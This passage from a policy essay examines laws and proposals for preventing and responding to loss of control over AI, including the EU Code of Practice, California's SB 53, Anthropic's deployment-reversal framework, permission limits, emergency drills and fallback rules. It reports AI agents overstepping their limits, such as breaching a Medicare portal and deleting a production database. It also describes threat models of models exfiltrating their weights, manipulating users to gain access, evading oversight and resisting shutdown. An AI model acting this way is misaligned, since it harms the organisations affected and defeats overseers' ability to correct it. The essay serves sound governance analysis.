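In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei cites this dilemma to explain why Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws. He thought a detailed safety law written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the most important risks. He says that under a rigid list of rules, 95 percent of a company's compliance work could easily go to requirements that hardly matter. Anthropic therefore favoured measures that kept options open and gave people more information, but Amodei now considers those measures insufficient.

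Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are easy and cheap to correct. People can prepare to withdraw a system without knowing which harm will appear. A hospital that can work without its AI is protected if the model turns out to be misaligned, if it has an ordinary bug, or if the supplier goes bankrupt. But switching off a model does nothing about a pathogen that somebody has already used it to design.

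### Legal duties on loss of control

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out detailed duties on loss of control. The Code is voluntary, but it helps companies meet obligations in the EU's AI Act that are already in force, as Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) explains.

Companies that sign the Code must define measurable risk tiers for loss of control, based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached, and the company must estimate when it will have a model that passes the next tier. It may proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable with a safety margin. The margin must account for safeguards that might fail and for later improvements in capability.

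If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably will be soon, the company has to act before proceeding, if necessary by restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Acting on foreseeable risks gives the company time to respond. But each company chooses its own tiers and margin, so two companies could reach opposite decisions about similar models.

Signatories also have to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. They have 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious harms.

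The deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. After the Medicare breach, a five-day limit would have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government more than three weeks sooner than it did, but it would not have shortened the weeks it took OpenAI to notice the breach.

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They have 15 days to report a loss of control that causes death or injury, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. They must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law doesn't let California block or withdraw a model.

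Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, likes the law's light-touch approach but notes that a company can comply with documents from which readers learn almost nothing. His example is xAI, whose framework describes its precautions only briefly and in general terms. Anthropic's framework for the same law covers sabotage and loss of control, and includes capability tiers and an incident response process.

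Companies' voluntary policies also include thresholds. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has one for models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight. A model reaches it once the company can't rule out that, without further safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control. This threshold has the advantage of coming before any loss of control, but deciding what a company "can't rule out" takes a lot of judgement.

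### The power to block or reverse a deployment

In his June essay, Amodei proposed regulating frontier models rather like aircraft. Outside testers would examine each model, and the government could have a model's release "blocked or reversed" if the model was not safe enough. Anthropic (2026) set out the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*, which would apply the rules to companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

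Under one option in the framework, a government agency could act when a company skipped a required evaluation, used an evaluator who was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, or gave the evaluator too little time or access. The agency could also act if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite existing safeguards. It could fine the company or stop it from deploying further models and, in extreme cases, restrict the use of models that people already rely on.

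Anthropic suggests several ways to prevent abuse of this power. For example, the agency might have to go to court to impose a restriction. In an emergency it could impose a temporary one, which would end after a set period unless the court upheld it. This applies the reasoning about option value to the regulator, since a mistaken restriction would be easy to reverse. Another suggestion is to bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. That would protect companies from political favouritism, but it would leave the agency powerless if every outside evaluator missed a danger that its own staff had found.

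OpenAI had published a weaker proposal eight days earlier. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a deployment, and most of what the proposal needs, including definitions of its thresholds, does not exist yet. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance. The spending and revenue thresholds in Anthropic's proposal partly address this criticism by exempting small competitors, but a growing company would face new costs just as it began to catch up.

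The US government soon showed that it could reverse a deployment without such a law. On 12 June, it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bullock explains that in practice this forced the company to withdraw Fable 5 from everyone. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The Commerce Department lifted it on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Bove (2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

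The episode is good evidence that a government can quickly withdraw a model that runs only on computers its developer controls. It provides little evidence about withdrawing a model that resists, or one that a country's hospitals and banks can't work without. Bullock objects that officials had to improvise with powers designed for other purposes, and that Anthropic got no due process. A law that set out the grounds for withdrawal and a right of appeal would fix much of this, and would also help companies plan for losing access to a model.

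### Apollo's three levers

Withdrawing a model is a drastic step, and people can often limit the damage it could do while continuing to use it. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research recommend concentrating on conditions outside the model, because researchers don't yet know which abilities and tendencies would lead to a loss of control. Stix and colleagues identify three such conditions:

- **Deployment context** is what people use the system for and where. Before deploying it, they should decide whether the setting is high-stakes, as critical infrastructure, the military and AI research are, and whether a failure could spread to connected systems.
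- **Affordances** are the resources and opportunities the system has for affecting the world, such as an internet connection or a link to a database. People should ask whether the task needs each one and consider everything it would make possible.
- **Permissions** are what the system may do with its affordances. It should have only those it needs for the task, a long-standing security principle called *least privilege*.

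When a coding agent deleted a company's production database, the context was a live business system, the affordance was a connection to the database, and the permission was the right to delete from it. The company could have prevented the loss by using the agent on a test copy, disconnecting it from the live data, or giving it read-only access.

Limits on permissions also give people more time. Suppose an AI agent pays a company's bills and can spend at most $20,000 a day. If the accountants take three days to notice a problem, the agent can lose no more than $60,000. Without a limit, it could empty the account on the first morning. Halving either the daily limit or the detection time halves the largest possible loss.

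A written limit on a capable system's permissions does not restrain it by itself. OpenAI's agent found a way into the Medicare portal without permission. Stix and colleagues also warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more access. Commercial pressure also favors broader permissions, since an agent that can do more without asking is usually more useful. A rule would therefore need to require technical barriers and repeated reviews, because permissions that were safe at deployment may have grown a year later.

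### Emergency plans

If prevention fails, officials have to recognise the emergency and agree on a response while they can still carry it out. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend shared criteria for detection, agreed procedures for alerting higher authorities, and regular exercises. They warn that containment may not work if a system has gained significant control over resources before anyone detects it.

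*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise in which RAND, a research organisation, tested how people might respond to uncontrolled AI. Participants played senior US national security officials. They first had to respond to a massive cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were spreading through the world's computer networks.

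The participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent, so quick attribution was very important. They also wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure and a plan to identify, track and shut down compromised machines. They thought the United States had no such plan and hadn't built the capabilities to carry one out. Four runs of an invented crisis are reasonable evidence of what officials would find missing in a real one, but they can't show how likely a real one is.

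Gruetzemacher argues that different causes call for different plans. If several AI systems interact too fast for people to follow, an automatic *circuit breaker* can stop them. US stock exchanges have one, which normally halts trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close. An AI system that deliberately resists would adapt to a fixed response, so officials would need increasingly severe measures that they had authorised and practised in advance.

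Officials also need to remove the threat before they lift containment, because a resisting system might leave behind dormant copies that could start spreading again.

Preparation makes leaders more willing to use these plans because it reduces the damage from a shutdown. An off switch gives people little control if it is too damaging to use. Suppose leaders see a 10 percent chance that a suspicious incident will grow into a disaster causing 500 units of loss. The expected loss is 50 units, so they would reject a network shutdown that causes 100. If hospitals and food suppliers had backups that cut the loss from the shutdown to 20 units, it would be worth ordering.

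China has begun to include AI in its national planning. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that the country's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics.

### What a fallback rule would require

A *fallback rule* would require an organisation to be able to provide an important service without its current AI system. A workable version would have to specify:

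- which services it covers, and the minimum level each must maintain
- the maximum time for restoring that level, which has to be shorter than users can safely wait
- how often the organisation must hold a reversibility drill
- what the fallback may depend on, since a backup that uses the same model would fail with it
- what happens after a failed drill, such as a ban on giving the AI further tasks until the organisation passes

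Financial regulators already have rules like this for ordinary technology. US stock exchanges must plan to resume trading by the next business day after a wide-scale disruption, and to restore their most critical systems within two hours. British banks have to set a maximum tolerable disruption for each important service and show that they can stay within it. Extending such rules to AI would mostly mean requiring organisations to plan for the loss of an AI system as well.

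The limit at which the organisation has to act must be lower than the longest outage users can tolerate. In the earlier example, annual drills took 4, 6, 9 and then 13.5 hours, and the longest tolerable outage was 12. If the operator were a hospital that needs a year to train new staff, and it waited for a drill to exceed 12 hours before acting, it would spend the next year unable to recover from an outage in time.

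| Hospital must act when a drill takes more than | Drill at which it acts | Restoration time when the new staff are ready, if the trend continues |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | Fourth (13.5 hours) | 20 hours |
| 8 hours | Third (9 hours) | 13.5 hours |
| 5.3 hours | Second (6 hours) | 9 hours |

The new staff get there in time only under the 5.3-hour limit. That limit is 12 hours divided by 1.5 twice, once for the year of training and once for the year that can pass between drills.

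Keeping people trained for work they rarely do is expensive, so a fallback rule should cover only services whose failure would do serious harm. Some AI services also have no human equivalent. If AI systems check all the world's software for flaws, no team of people could take over at the same speed, so a regulator might have to accept a slower service or a second AI system from another developer. The second system would not help if it shared the flaw that made the first one fail.

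Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that damaging AI incidents may become persistent. If so, organisations would use their fallbacks regularly, which would make their expense easier to justify.

### Triggers without numbers, and triggers that come too late

Most of these rules include no numerical measure of how close people are to losing control. Their numbers usually measure something else, such as reporting deadlines. The Office of Representative Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk by the amount of harm, with almost the same figures as Anthropic's leaked draft bill. But a country could lose much of its ability to correct AI systems without anyone being hurt.

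| Rule | Condition for acting | Number for the condition | Could it apply before control is lost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code's duty to withdraw or restrict a model | Risks are unacceptable or soon will be | Each company sets its own tiers | Yes |
| California's incident reports | Loss of control causes death or injury | One person | No |
| Google DeepMind's 2025 threshold | Company can't rule out that the model would undermine control | None | Yes |
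| Anthropic's proposed power to restrict models | An assessment finds a significant risk of catastrophe | None | Yes |
| Fallback rule | Restoring a service takes too long | Hours | Yes |

California's condition is clear, and the state can learn from each report. But a report can arrive only after the harm has happened, and if that harm is a permanent loss of control, nobody will be able to use the lesson.

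Loss of control may not involve an obvious event to report. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux warns that "there might not be some clear, dramatic moment" when people lose their agency, the capacity to set and pursue their own goals. The loss might feel like a convenience. A rule that applies only once people have lost control might therefore never take effect.

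One alternative is the scale of numbered warning levels proposed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, Level 3 a consistent pattern across several uses, and Level 4 widespread incidents, strategic concealment or measurable harm. At Level 5, control mechanisms have fundamentally failed and corrective measures don't work. In August 2026, the institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* placed three recent incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2.

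A government could attach a duty to each level, so that companies had to act well before Level 5. But the boundaries between levels would cause disputes. Agents from two companies broke into real systems within a few months, which someone could reasonably call the consistent pattern of Level 3. The scale also depends on incidents that people have noticed, so a company could stay at a low level by monitoring less.

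Regulators could avoid that problem by measuring the means of control directly. Barrett and colleagues describe how a control system can deteriorate gradually until it fails, through faults in its sensors, faults in the devices that carry out its decisions, or delays in its signals. For an AI system, a regulator could set limits on the share of agent activity that monitors cover, the time from an alert to a shutdown, and the number of people who can order one. Each limit would need a margin for response time, like the one in the hospital example.

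A rule needs a required action as well as a clear trigger. Bullock notes that under the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, a developer might not have to change anything even if an auditor it hired found its precautions inadequate. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) consulted 24 US specialists for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* and found limited optimism about most legal measures against AI catastrophes.

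### Threats that pace rules would miss

A fallback rule would be most useful against growing dependence on AI. If a power company dismissed its experienced staff, a failed drill would reveal the lost expertise, which a pace limit would not detect. Like the drills it relies on, though, the rule would protect particular services better than it would protect political influence.

Limits on affordances and permissions also apply to models that already exist. Better barriers around OpenAI's agent might have prevented the Medicare breach. Such limits could also prevent harm from an old model in a new setting, such as when a bank lets a two-year-old system move customers' money.

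Rules about who can stop a system could make it harder for a few people to seize power. Amodei suggests that autonomous weapons should answer to courts and legislatures as well as to commanders, perhaps by giving judges or a review panel access to an off switch. He would also ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. These rules would have to be in place before machines replace soldiers, because a ruler with an obedient robot army could ignore the judges.

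Runaway research inside a company is harder to catch with these rules. A power to withdraw models from the market does not affect a model that the company never sells, and a hospital's fallback does not help people supervise a system that is designing its own successor. California's summaries of internal risks would give the state some information, but they could arrive months apart, and the company might build several new models in between.
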